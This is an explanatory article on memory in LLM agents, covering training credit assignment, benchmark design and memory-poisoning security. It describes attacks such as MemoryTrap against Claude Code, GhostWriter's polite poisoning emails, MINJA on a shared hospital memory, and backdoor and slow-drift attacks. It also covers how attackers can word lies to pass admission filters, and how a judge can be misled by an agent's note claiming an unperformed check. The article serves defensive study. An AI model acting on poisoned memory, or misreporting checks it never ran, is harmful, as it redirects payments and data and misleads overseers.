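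On ALFWorld, the 1.5B model reached 96.1 per cent with the full method and 93.0 per cent when it used only the average return at each screen, without passing values between screens. That is a difference of four tasks out of the 128 in each test. The full method reached 81.5 per cent on WebShop. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a model that reads images reached 82.8 per cent, against 76.6 for GiGPO.

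Ren and colleagues report a lead of 5.6 points over HGPO on ALFWorld, based on a score of 90.5 per cent for HGPO. The HGPO paper reports 92.8 or 94.9 per cent, depending on the length of history, and against those scores the lead would be 3.3 or 1.2 points. The WebShop results are even harder to compare, because Ren and colleagues stopped runs after 15 steps, while the HGPO experiments allowed 30.

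Merging runs assumes that a screen has the same future however the agent reached it, which is the Markov property again. Suppose one invoice agent opens the current approval table, learns the limit, and goes on to the payment screen, where it decides correctly. A second agent goes straight to the payment screen and decides wrongly. One success in two runs gives the payment screen a value of 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. At the starting screen, the two actions then have these values:

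$$Q(\text{go straight on}) = 0.98 \times 0.49 \approx 0.480, \qquad Q(\text{open the table}) = 0.98^2 \times 0.49 \approx 0.471$$

Opening the table made the payment right, but it gets the lower value because it takes an extra step. Dividing by the spread turns this tiny gap into credits of about +1 and −1, unless a minimum on the divisor prevents it. An average of complete returns would have given 0.94 for opening the table and 0 for going straight on. The map can't record what the first agent learned, which is only in that agent's context.

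Ren and colleagues prove that a small enough shift towards actions with positive credit cannot lower the discounted chance of success. They make clear that the proof concerns the merged map, so it doesn't cover cases where the map has merged screens with different futures. In ALFWorld, they reduce the risk of such merges by including facts like the agent's location and what it is holding in each screen's description, but they leave out the recent interactions that the model reads in its prompt.

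### Recent states and the memory store

In the HGPO and BLPO experiments, the model could read a history of the last two or four steps of the current task. Agents with a memory store can differ in ways that such a history doesn't show. If the six invoice agents read their notes five steps before they reached the invoice and their screens matched from then on, every group in HGPO with $K = 4$ would mix agents that had good notes with agents that had bad ones. Each level would give x the same false advantage, so the weighted average would be 0.33 for any $\alpha$.

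The difference in memory may never appear on a screen. HGPO's formula matches environment states, but a memory system can put a retrieved note directly in the context window. Two runs can then have identical sequences of screens while one model's context contains the correct account number and the other's contains the old one.

Summaries are a further problem because HGPO can't divide them into steps, as He and colleagues point out. They suggest grouping memories by the similarity of their embeddings instead. That might work for summaries that differ only in wording, but it could also group a summary that includes the 50-euro limit with one that omits it.

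Starting every run in a group with a copy of the same memory store would remove the initial differences, but the runs could diverge again as soon as the agents wrote or retrieved different notes. Comparing steps only when their whole memory stores match would catch those later differences too, but it would leave most steps with no other step to compare with.

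## How memory distorts tests of agents

Differences in memory also distort the tests developers run after training. A benchmark usually reports the average result over a set of tasks, and readers take that number as a property of the agent. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, the number also depends on which tasks came first, how they went and what the memory store held at the start.

### Why the order of the tasks matters

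Let $y_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 if it fails. The score over $n$ tasks is:

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

Most agent benchmarks start every task with a fresh context window, a clean environment and no memory of the other tasks. This makes the tasks separate trials, so you can run them in any order, or all at once, and expect the same average score. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, point out that tests such as SWE-bench and WebArena typically confine each task to a single session, so an agent can do well without remembering anything from earlier sessions.

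When memory carries over between tasks, the result of task $i$ depends on the store $M_{i-1}$, which depends on everything before it. Suppose a test consists of two invoices from the packaging supplier. The clerk is available during invoice A, so the agent can ask about the freight charge and save the answer. The clerk is away during invoice B, so the agent handles that invoice correctly only if its notes already explain the charge.

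| Order | Invoice A | Invoice B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B, memory kept | right | right | 100% |
| B then A, memory kept | right | wrong | 50% |
| Either order, memory reset after each invoice | right | wrong | 50% |

The model, the invoices and the grader are the same in every row. Both scores for the agent with memory are correct, but one is for an agent that has dealt with this supplier before and the other is for one that hasn't. If a published average doesn't state the order, readers can't tell which kind of agent it describes.

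Earlier failures matter too. Suppose the agent handles A correctly 80 per cent of the time and saves a sound note only when it does. It then gets B right with probability 0.9 if it has the note and 0.2 if it doesn't. With A first, the expected score is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.8 + (0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2)\right] = 0.78$$

With B first, the average is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. If the agent makes a mistake on A, it now gets that invoice wrong and is much less likely to get the next one right.

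What the memory store contains at the start of a test can also change the result. If it already contained the freight note, the order of these two invoices would hardly matter. Old entries can also crowd out new ones. Yang and colleagues found that, with Letta, a store full of ordinary conversations kept the poison from affecting any later session.

Order may also explain part of the 2.4-point gap between LUCID's two runs on the same database questions, though the model's randomness could have contributed too.

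### Comparing an agent with a reset copy

To find out what memory contributes, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends matching a stateful agent, which keeps what it has learned, with a copy whose memory is reset. The difference in performance on the task at position $t$ is:

$$\Delta P_t = P_{\text{stateful}}(t) - P_{\text{reset}}(t)$$

In the invoice example with A first, the difference on B is 0.76 − 0.2 = 0.56. With B first, the difference is zero on both invoices. Subtracting the scores removes the effect of task difficulty, because both agents face the same task, but it doesn't remove the effect of order.

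A comparison between an agent with memory and one without is fair only if memory is the sole difference. Both agents need the same model, tools, prompts, grader, and context and computing budgets. Budgets are easy to get wrong because the agent with memory spends tokens writing and reading notes. Hajimiri and colleagues allowed for this by giving the agent without memory more steps, but an equal number of steps might have produced a different winner.

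*Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) applies the same idea to poisoning. Its clean and poisoned stores both contain a bank of unrelated memories, $B$, and a helpful record, $\Delta M^+$. The poisoned store also contains a record that supports the attacker's answer, $\Delta M^-$:

$$M^c = B \cup \Delta M^+, \qquad M^p = B \cup \Delta M^+ \cup \Delta M^-$$

The experimenters then change one stage of memory at a time while holding the model, query, prompts, background memory and remaining memory operations fixed. This lets them attribute a difference to one stage, which they couldn't do by comparing whole products such as OpenClaw and HERMES.

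A gain measured straight after a lesson may not last. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* therefore proposes measuring it again after a delay $d$ and an amount $m$ of intervening experience, and reporting the share that remains:

$$\frac{\Delta_i(d,m)}{\Delta_i^0}$$

Here $\Delta_i^0$ is the immediate gain on skill $i$ over the reset agent, and $\Delta_i(d,m)$ is the gain measured later. If the freight note first raises success from 50 to 90 per cent, and three months later the agent with memory succeeds 70 per cent of the time while its reset copy succeeds 50 per cent of the time, half of the gain remains. The ratio measures retention only if the immediate gain is positive.

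Tests need to measure delay and intervening experience separately. An agent that sits idle for three months may keep its freight note intact, while one that handles 40 similar suppliers in a week may no longer find the note in its search results.

### What a reset has to clear

"Reset" can mean several things, and *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles memory in three ways. In tests of memory within a task, the agent gets a new memory for each task. In tests of learning across tasks, it keeps its memory for a group of related tasks, and the memory is reset before the next group. In the third arrangement, the agent builds a memory in one environment, and that memory is frozen while the agent works in another. Freezing the memory tests whether old lessons transfer, but not whether the agent continues to learn.

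How to reset an agent's memory depends on where it is stored. For text in the context window, a new session is enough, unless the software saves the model's internal calculations for reuse, in which case it has to discard those too. If the agent has learned through further training, a reset means restoring the original weights. For a memory store, a reset has to restore the text and any saved scores and usage counts, since the scores and counts can affect what the agent retrieves.

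A better control restores the same initial store before each task instead of emptying it. For example, a firm would normally give an invoice agent the approval rules before deploying it. If the reset copy loses those rules, the agent that keeps its memory will appear to have learned something that the firm supplied.

The environment can act as a second memory. Suppose the reset agent loses its notes but can still read a ledger of the last three months of payments. It could look up how the packaging supplier's earlier invoices were handled, which would shrink the measured benefit of the notes. Testers have to decide whether the ledger should carry over, and apply the same decision to both agents.

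An agent "without memory" in a benchmark may still have access to the past. In one EvoMemBench comparison, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 reads a long text either directly or through a memory system such as Mem0. On questions from LongMemEval, a test of recall over long conversations, the model scored 32.3 per cent with the raw text and 52.0 per cent with Mem0. On simple questions about facts that had changed, it scored 65 per cent with the raw text and 49 per cent with Mem0. The comparison shows when a memory system works better than reading everything, but not how much the agent gained from the past, because the model had access to it in both cases.

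Runs counted as separate must also be isolated from one another, because a shared folder would carry information between them just as a memory store does.

### Why one long run counts once

An early event can affect every later task in a sequence. Suppose a test has 500 tasks, and in the first one the agent is equally likely to save a useful lesson or a misleading one. With the useful lesson it completes 60 per cent of the remaining tasks, and with the misleading one it completes 50 per cent. The usual formula treats the run as 500 separate trials and gives a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of:

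$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

That is 2.2 percentage points. But if you repeated the whole sequence many times, the scores would cluster around 50 and 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. So a single run would look more than twice as precise as it is. Adding another 500 tasks wouldn't help much, because the same first lesson would affect them all.

Each repeat of the test must therefore rerun the whole sequence from a fresh copy of the initial store. Ten such sequences would reduce the standard error of the average to about 1.7 points. Repeating the tasks in one order measures the variation caused by the agent's own randomness, while using several orders also includes the variation caused by task order. These repeats use up task attempts, so a developer who can run only 5,000 may have to choose between one pass through 5,000 different tasks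 and ten passes through 500.

### Tasks that need earlier sessions

He, Wang and colleagues designed the MemoryArena benchmark so that later work depends on earlier work. It has 701 tasks, each a chain of subtasks spread over several sessions. A chain has 6.9 subtasks on average and takes 57 actions.

The 150 shopping tasks require products that fit together. For example, an agent that has bought a 75-inch television must later choose a stand that can hold it. In the 270 travel tasks, the agent starts with one traveller's itinerary and adds five to eight companions. One companion may want to join Rebecca for dinner on the second day, or ask for a hotel rated at least two levels above hers. Another 221 tasks involve web searches that add one condition at a time. The last 60 follow derivations from research papers, 40 in mathematics and 20 in physics.

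For its web search tasks, MemoryArena excludes every question that an agent with search tools could answer in a single interaction, since it wouldn't test memory between sessions. People also checked each remaining chain of steps and discarded it if an earlier step needed information from a later one. The order is therefore part of the task, so MemoryArena tests whether agents can carry information forward but doesn't measure how they would perform if the steps were reordered.

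Agents that score near the maximum on LoCoMo, a test of recall from past conversations, completed few of these tasks. He, Wang and colleagues conclude that success at recall doesn't show that an agent can use memory to guide its actions. Their benchmark is closer to the invoice agent's job than LoCoMo is.

A low completion rate doesn't always reflect bad memory. An agent with perfect memory that got each subtask right 90 per cent of the time would complete only about 48 per cent of chains with seven independent subtasks ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). Some subtasks are also hard even without the memory demands, especially the research-level mathematics. Testing a copy of the agent with its memory reset would show whether memory helps at all, but that copy would fail many later subtasks by design. To measure how much memory falls short, testers could give another copy the correct facts from earlier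 sessions. If that copy also failed a subtask, better memory wouldn't have been enough to complete it.

### Stored, delivered, used and helpful

When memory doesn't improve a score, the reason may lie at any of four points, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls preservation, access, utilization and effect.

| State of an entry | Evidence for it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
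| Stored | The entry is in the memory store | The search never returns it |
| Delivered | Its text is in the context window | The agent ignores it |
| Used | The agent acts on it, and nothing else it knew explains the action | The action makes no difference or does harm |
| Helpful | The agent does better than a matched copy without the entry | The benefit may not extend to other tasks |

An improvement to one stage of a memory system can be lost at the next stage or make that stage worse. For example, a larger store loses fewer entries but gives the search more near-matches to choose from.

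Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined the later points in 8,000 recorded runs on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agents worked with three memory systems (MemGovern, Mem0 and TencentDB Agent Memory) in four configurations. The share of tasks solved stayed within 0.4 percentage points (two tasks) of the result without memory. Runs without memory differed from one another by more than that.

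A result like this could mean that memory did nothing, or that it helped and harmed about equally. To find out which, Xu and colleagues developed MemUse, a method for tracing each memory entry from its delivery to the end of the run. Software records the exact text the agent received and everything else in its context window at that moment. An LLM judge then assesses whether the entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether it influenced the agent's actions, and what followed.

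An agent may act in line with a note for another reason, so it matters whether the note's information was new. If the agent has just opened a file showing that a function needs two arguments, and a note repeats this, a correct call isn't evidence that it used the note. In two of the three systems, most note deliveries only repeated text the agent could still see.

Most delivered entries were irrelevant to the task. Agents left between 51 and 80 per cent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the system. If fewer than half of a system's entries were relevant, then fewer than one in four was both relevant and used. When agents acted on an entry, it helped them far more often than it misdirected them. The flat scores therefore seem to come mainly from unused memory, and only slightly from good and bad advice cancelling out.

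Final outcomes did not reliably show whether memory had helped or harmed a run. Of the runs in which an entry helped, 23.2 per cent still failed. Harmful use appeared in only 16 runs, five of which succeeded, so the true success rate after harmful use could be anywhere from about 11 to 59 per cent. A stored score that marked every entry in a successful run as good would have rewarded the misleading entries in those five runs.

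"Helped" here means that the judge identified a benefit in the record, not that a matched run without the entry did worse. The judge also had each task's reference solution, which someone studying a deployed agent would normally lack. MemUse can work without a reference solution, but these 8,000 runs don't show how well.

### How much one memory helps one task

A direct test of helpfulness runs the same task with and without one entry. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, define the usefulness of memory $m$ for task $t$ as:

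$$\Delta U(m,t) = R_{\text{with}}(t) - R_{\text{without}}(t)$$

$R$ is the reward for the answer with or without the memory. Both versions use the same random seed and the same filler, which consists of four unrelated records of 1,500 to 5,000 tokens each. Without the filler, removing the memory would leave the context empty, so the comparison would mix the effect of that memory with the effect of having any text at all. The researchers also recorded the memory's position in the text because it can affect the result.

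The memories were records of web pages that agents had visited. They were written without access to the later questions, so the answers could not be copied in on purpose. The researchers paired 60 memories with 218 questions in 1,157 combinations, and the model gpt-oss-120b answered each question in a single call. A program checked which memories contained the correct answers.

The same memory produced an average gain 0.33 higher on questions whose answer it contained than on comparable questions (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.46), with a correct answer scored as 1. The difference was 0.50 in a new session with randomised positions and 0.60 with another model. Summaries and structured records gave smaller gains than the raw text, even when the total context length was the same.

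A page containing the answer helps, as expected, but the individual results were unstable, which matters more to anyone testing memory. In a pilot, moving the memory to another position changed the answer in 8 of 12 cases. In the larger experiment, it changed about 10 per cent of the "helped", "unchanged" and "hurt" labels. When the researchers paired memories with random questions, the memories corrected 11.8 per cent of wrong answers and made 14.5 per cent of right answers wrong. Some of those changes may have come from adding any text at all, since the experiment did not test irrelevant text of the same length.

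A memory can appear to help with one task and hurt with another even when its value doesn't depend on the task. The researchers ran a simulation in which each memory had a fixed effect and each task a fixed difficulty, with no special match between them, and 53.5 to 92.0 per cent of memories still appeared to help with some tasks and hurt with others. The averages in this study are therefore much more reliable than a judgment about a single memory, and a stored score based on one comparison would often be wrong.

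In the same experiment, many relevant memories were missed before delivery. A standard search placed only 40 per cent of the memories containing the answer in its top ten results, though chance would have placed about 1 per cent there.

None of the gains carried over to programming. Even raw memories had no measurable effect in 40 usable combinations from SWE-bench Verified or 154 pairs from SciCode, a benchmark of scientific code. That agrees with the flat scores Xu and colleagues found, though 40 combinations are too few to rule out a small effect. Answering a factual question in one call is also a much simpler use of memory than repairing a program over dozens of steps.

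### Harm that appears later

Safety tests often judge each of an agent's steps separately, such as reading a document, saving a note or sending an email. This works badly when the harm comes from a combination of steps. For example, an agent might save a supplier's new contact address and, weeks later, send the firm's invoices to it. Each step is normal by itself, but if the address came from an attacker, the attacker receives the invoices.

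A computer scientist at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attack trajectories against agents with memory. They tested four kinds of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The Regina researcher describes the study in an article from The Conversation, which Stuff also carries.

Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could evade checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives, and slow drift consists of changes too small to look suspicious, like the successive summaries that lost the 50-euro limit. In some attacks, behaviour also looked worrying at one stage and less so at another before the attack developed, so a test at a single point could be falsely reassuring. The article is evidence that step-by-step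 checks miss some attacks, but it gives no detection rates.

A longer test helps only if it includes the right occasion. Suppose a poisoned note concerns a kind of invoice that makes up one in 50, and the agent always acts on the note when one arrives. With independent draws, a test of ten invoices has this chance of exposing it:

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

The test would need 149 invoices to reach 95 per cent. Testers can shorten the test by choosing later tasks that resemble the suspicious entry, but only if they know which entry to suspect.

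The order of an agent's steps can reveal an attack that the individual steps don't. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that make a visible memory call to look up where to send information. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a fact from memory before sending an email. A checker can look for this sequence if it sees the whole run, but not if it sees only the email. The signal is absent in systems that insert memory automatically, because they leave no such call in the record.

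### When a judge reads the agent's notes

An LLM judge that reads the whole transcript also reads the notes the agent retrieved or wrote. It may then grade the agent's account of the work instead of the work itself.

A note can describe something that never happened. Suppose the invoice agent writes, "Bank details confirmed with the supplier by phone." A judge that relies on this note may credit the agent with a check that appears nowhere in its tool calls. The agent might have copied the sentence from an older case without intending to deceive anyone.

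The judge can also take its grading standard from the agent's notes. Suppose two agents each pay an invoice with a 400-euro difference. The first agent's notes give the correct limit of 50 euros, and the second's give 500. A judge that takes the limit from the notes will fail the first agent and pass the second, even though both made the same payment and the second has the corrupted memory. If the judge and the agent run on similar models, the judge may also repeat the misreading that produced the wrong note.

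MemUse depends on a judge that reads memory, so Xu and colleagues restrict the evidence it can use. The judge sees the text that reached the agent, but not confidence scores or labels that exist only in the memory system's records. It must cite steps from the run, and a program checks that it has read them in full. These checks make it harder for the judge to accept a claim without looking at the record, but it can still misinterpret what it reads.

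Testers can measure how much a judge depends on notes by keeping the actions and the final result the same and changing only the notes. For the invoice agent, they could have the judge grade the same payment with and without the sentence about the phone call. If no call appears in the log, the sentence shouldn't raise the grade.

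## How to protect, check and repair the memory store

A firm can check a memory entry when the system writes it, when a search retrieves it and when the agent acts on it. It also needs a way to clean up after bad entries that get past the checks. Every check also blocks some good entries or slows the agent down.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists memory and context poisoning among its top ten risks for agents. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by the co-lead of that entry, argues that stored context deserves the same scrutiny as login credentials. Its example is MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. The attack begins when a user copies a code repository and lets Claude Code install packages it has found to be missing. Hostile content then moves from the project into the agent's memory, its system prompt and its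 global hooks, which are scripts that run automatically as the agent works. From there it can affect other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, so a poisoned memory no longer has the system prompt's authority.

### Recording where an entry came from

Provenance is a record of where a memory entry came from and which earlier material went into it. Without it, an entry such as "the packaging supplier's account ends in 77" looks the same whether the agent read it in a signed contract or in a stranger's email. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends writing an entry only if it has such a record and reflects what the user legitimately wants. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers strip suspected injections before an entry is written, and a second check compares explicit memory writes with the user's intent. Microsoft gives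 no error rates for either safeguard.

The software that receives the text has to record where it came from, because a model can lose track of its sources. Even an accurate record shows only the origin of a claim, not whether it is true. A genuine supplier can send a wrong account number, and an attacker can take over a colleague's mailbox and send false claims from it.

Checks must also cover every route into the store. AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* warns against checking only outside input and letting tool results, messages between agents and merged memories in unchecked. That gap would be serious for the invoice agent, which gets most of its text from tools. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* software screens every read and write between an agent and its store. It also keeps a digital fingerprint of entries that should never change, such as the user's identity, to detect tampering. A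 fingerprint can't reveal that an entry was false from the start, but screening reads gives the software a second chance to catch such an entry before it becomes what Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* calls a "privileged input".

### Separating facts from instructions

A memory store can keep facts separate from instructions and accept instructions only from authorized people. An outside email could then add a supplier's phone number but not a standing instruction to forward invoices. False facts would still get through. An email saying "Our bank account has changed" contains no instruction, but an agent whose job is to pay invoices will send money to the new account.

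Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) exploited this in *When Agents Remember Too Much* with GhostWriter, an attack that reaches an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations. One email introduces the attacker as a new colleague who handles records for a client, and politely asks the reader to include her when sending contracts. Across five memory systems and four models, about 98 per cent of the attacks entered memory, and they later changed the agent's behaviour about 60 per cent of the time on average.

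Prompt-injection detectors did badly against politely worded attacks. A detector that used GPT-5.4-mini flagged 85 per cent of attacks phrased as orders but only 6 per cent of the polite ones. Another detector, DataFilter, flagged no attacks of either kind. Dash and colleagues likewise found, using MPBench, that defences against prompt injection leave gaps when the target is memory.

For entries that could redirect money or private data, the system can ask a person to confirm them. Until someone answers, it keeps the entry in quarantine, where staff can read it but the agent can't act on it. When a supplier's account changes, the clerk could phone the number in the contract rather than the one in the email. This would catch a false account number before it did any damage, but a supplier whose account really had changed would wait longer to be paid. The list of entries that need confirmation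 also has to be short, because staff who are asked about every supplier's freight habits may soon approve everything without reading it.

### An automatic admission policy

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, uses LLM judges and fixed rules to decide what an agent may store. Its first and loosest policy asks a judge only whether an entry will be useful. The second has the judge score the entry from 0 to 1 on four points, from which software calculates its usefulness $U$ and its danger $V$:

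$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1 - o)$$

Here $u$ is the entry's future use and $r$ is the reliability of its information. The type score $t$ is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a way of working, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score $o$ is 1 for the user, 0.8 for internal mail, 0.5 for a client's mail and 0.2 for an untrusted sender. The system saves the entry if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6.

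An instruction from an untrusted sender has a danger score of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the system rejects it. If the same sender supplies a false bank account and the judge treats it as contact details, the danger score is only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the judge also rates the entry as essential but unreliable, its usefulness is 0.6 and the system saves it. The formula therefore doesn't stop untrusted senders from planting false facts. In the experiments, at least 70 per cent of the polite attacks still entered memory under this policy with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

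Under the strictest policy, a judge scores each entry on a seven-point checklist, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone could verify it. A bad score for behaviour change is enough to reject the entry. If the entry passes, a second judge reads the scores and the record of the entry's origin, looking for signs that the text manipulated the first judge.

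This policy let in 15 per cent of the polite attacks on average when GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the judges, but 77 per cent when the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Torres and colleagues then added a screen at retrieval, which drops entries that are irrelevant, that contradict trusted information, or that come from untrusted sources and contain instructions or unverifiable claims. Together, the policy and the screen kept the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour below 12 per cent with the three larger models and at about 20 per cent with Llama.

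To measure the loss of usefulness, they gave each agent a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier plans, then tested its recall and tool use. With the memory system A-Mem, the strict policy or the retrieval screen usually lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. ExpeL, which stores successful plans of action, lost more usefulness as the policies became stricter, possibly because plans resemble the instructions the policies try to keep out.

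The trade-off looks favourable, but one invented week contains few of the rare exceptions that a strict filter might lose. The weights in the formulas were also chosen by intuition, and none of the attacks was designed to get past the defence. An attacker who knew the checklist could word a lie as a plain, useful and plausible fact.

### The health-record agent

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested MINJA, an attack that poisons memory through ordinary-looking queries. The target was a hospital assistant whose memory all staff share. The attacker's queries claimed that patient A's data had moved to patient B's number. The attack succeeded if the assistant later used B's record when asked how long A's last stay in intensive care was.

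They tried 50 wordings of the attack, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate entries, two of which concerned patient A. The agent retrieved up to three entries for each question, and in later runs up to five or ten.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
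| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The search ranked entries by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The poisoned entries ranked lower because they mentioned B as well as patient A, while the question and the two genuine entries about patient A mentioned only A. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving more entries did, because the results then included the lower-ranked poisoned entries. In the last row, the store held six legitimate entries and four poisoned ones, so a search for ten could return all of them.

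Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be much harder in a real hospital with millions of records. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that genuine entries on the same subject can push poisoned entries out of the results. Records about other patients would compete less with the poisoned entries, so a patient nobody had asked about would have less protection. The test also covered only one pair of patients and one question. Zang and colleagues' tuned attack usually worked even with 1,000 ordinary memories in the store.

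The second half of the study tested a defence based on trust scores. An LLM guard checked whether the agent's code was safe and relevant and produced the right answer. Software then looked for dangerous code and known attack phrases, adjusted the score, and stored an entry only if its score was high enough. At retrieval, the score fell with the entry's age, and the agent ignored entries below a threshold. The researchers ran 101 attack queries against this system with each of two models.

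With GPT-4o-mini, the defence considered 23 entries for storage and rejected all of them. The highest score was 0.4. This kept poison out of memory at this stage, but it also left the agent with nothing to learn from. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence rejected 69 of 151 entries and accepted the other 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the accepted entries, 54 were poisoned and 28 were harmless. The poisoned entries contained the marker "Knowledge:", which is on the study's own list of warning signs.

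Calibrating the threshold carefully, as Sunil and colleagues recommend, wouldn't have kept the poisoned entries out of memory in the Gemini run. Every rejected entry scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between 0.4 and 1.0 would have admitted the same 54 poisoned entries, and a lower one could only have admitted more. Lowering scores as entries aged wouldn't have separated poisoned entries from harmless ones either, because both started at the same value. The score itself was at fault, because it reflected how convincing an entry looked to the model. It failed even though it could draw on the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital wouldn't have. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that a patient's number has changed against a database that the agent can't alter.

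### Limits at retrieval

MINJA also depends on one user's entries reaching another user. AWS recommends dividing memory by user, session or task and giving each agent access only to the parts its task needs. Microsoft points out that software outside the model has to enforce these limits, since hostile text can make a model ignore an instruction. This division would have stopped the attack on patient A, but hospital staff share a memory so that one person's solved query can help the next. Dividing memory also doesn't protect against a hostile document that the user opens in their own session.

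A trust weight is less strict than a ban because it lowers a note's score without excluding the note. Suppose a stranger's note matches a query at 0.9 but has a trust weight of 0.3, while the clerk's note matches at 0.8 and has a weight of 0.9. Multiplying match by weight gives the stranger's note 0.27 and the clerk's 0.72, so the clerk's note ranks higher. That is the right result if the stranger is lying, but the wrong one if the stranger is the supplier's new accountant with a genuine correction. The Gemini run showed that the weights are only as reliable as the evidence used to set them.

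Expiry dates limit how long an agent relies on entries that were once true but may be outdated. The invoice agent could stop using an approval limit at the end of the quarter unless it had read the current table again. This requires an extra lookup and can remove a correct rule when the agent needs it. A conflict check can catch an outdated limit before it expires. If a search finds limits of both 100,000 and 50,000, the agent opens the table or asks. The check can't help when the store contains only the old limit.

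### Fresh authorisation before acting

Some poison will get past every filter, so the agent's most consequential actions shouldn't depend on memory alone. Before the invoice agent pays a new account, the payment software could compare the account number with the firm's official supplier record and require the finance manager's approval if they differ. A note in memory that the manager has already approved the change wouldn't count, because an attacker could have written it. The approval would have to be recorded in a system the agent can't edit, and apply to that specific account and payment.

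This check limits the damage from poison, drift and the agent's own mistakes, because it doesn't depend on how the false number got into memory. A person has to spend time on each exception. The check also covers only the actions on the list, so an agent that may send email without approval could still pass a supplier's prices to a competitor.

### Why deleting one note isn't enough

Suppose the false account number did get through, and nobody noticed until the real supplier complained in June. By then the invoice agent's store might contain four entries that repeat the mistake.

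| Entry | What it says | What it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Note, 3 March | The packaging supplier's account now ends in 77 | The attacker's email |
| Case, 14 March | Paid the supplier at the account ending in 77; success | The note |
| Summary, 31 March | 41 invoices paid; the packaging supplier's account ends in 77 | The case and 40 genuine payments |
| Rule, 2 April | This supplier's account changes by email are reliable | The note and the case |

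Even if the clerk deletes the note, the July search can still find the account number in the summary or the case. The rule is worse, because it would help the attacker's next email succeed. An agent built on Anti-Persistence would never have stored the rule, but it would have kept the case.

With complete provenance, a program can start from the email and find all four entries. The firm can then delete the note and the rule, mark the payment as a mistake and rewrite the summary from the 40 genuine payments. It can do this only if it still has the original records, which take up space and may contain personal data it would rather not keep. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from its source text to its effects in later conversations. Copilot's audit log already records when a memory changes.

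It is also hard to decide what counts as derived. The agent may have had a poisoned note in its context window without using it. If every entry in the window counts as a source, suspicion spreads fast. Suppose 5 per cent of a store is suspect and each new entry is written with ten old ones in view. If those ten are independent draws, the chance that at least one is suspect is:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

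Two in five new entries would then be suspect, though most would probably be harmless. A stricter definition, such as counting only entries the agent cites, would miss influences the agent doesn't mention.

Rolling the store back to its 2 March state avoids the tracing, but it removes three months of genuine lessons along with all four entries. AWS recommends keeping an append-only history of versions so that investigators can replay what happened. Replaying the log without the attacker's email would recover some of the lost lessons, but the log would still show the 14 March payment as successful, and the system could learn the false account number from it again. Someone has to correct the payment's recorded outcome as well as remove the email.

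Neither method recovers the money or affects copies stored elsewhere. The more advanced levels of the AWS guidance call for software that tells other agents to quarantine entries affected by an invented fact. Recovering from MemoryTrap would also require cleaning the hooks, which are outside the memory store.

### The SSGM proposal

Lam and colleagues combine several of these controls in a design called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). Lam and colleagues put a layer of software between the agent and its store, so that the agent can propose a change to memory but can't make one directly. The write rule is:

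$$M_t = M_{t-1} \cup G(\Delta M, M_{\text{core}})$$

$\Delta M$ is the proposed update and $M_{\text{core}}$ a set of protected facts. The gate $G$ passes the update on if it doesn't contradict those facts and otherwise returns nothing. At retrieval, a second gate checks who is asking, where each entry came from and how recently the agent used it successfully. In the formula for this step, the search picks its top results before the gate removes the unsuitable ones, so if stale notes fill the top places, the agent may get nothing, even if a good entry was next on the list.

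The design also keeps an append-only log of raw observations beside the working memory and regularly corrects the memory against it. If each rewrite adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and the system corrects the memory every $N$ rewrites, the accumulated error stays below about $N\varepsilon$, plus any error the correction leaves. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 1,000 rewrites could add up to an error of 1, but corrections every 50 rewrites would hold it near 0.05. The proof assumes that the correction works, which is the difficult part. It also measures error against the truth, but the software can only check the memory against the log, which would contain the attacker's email.

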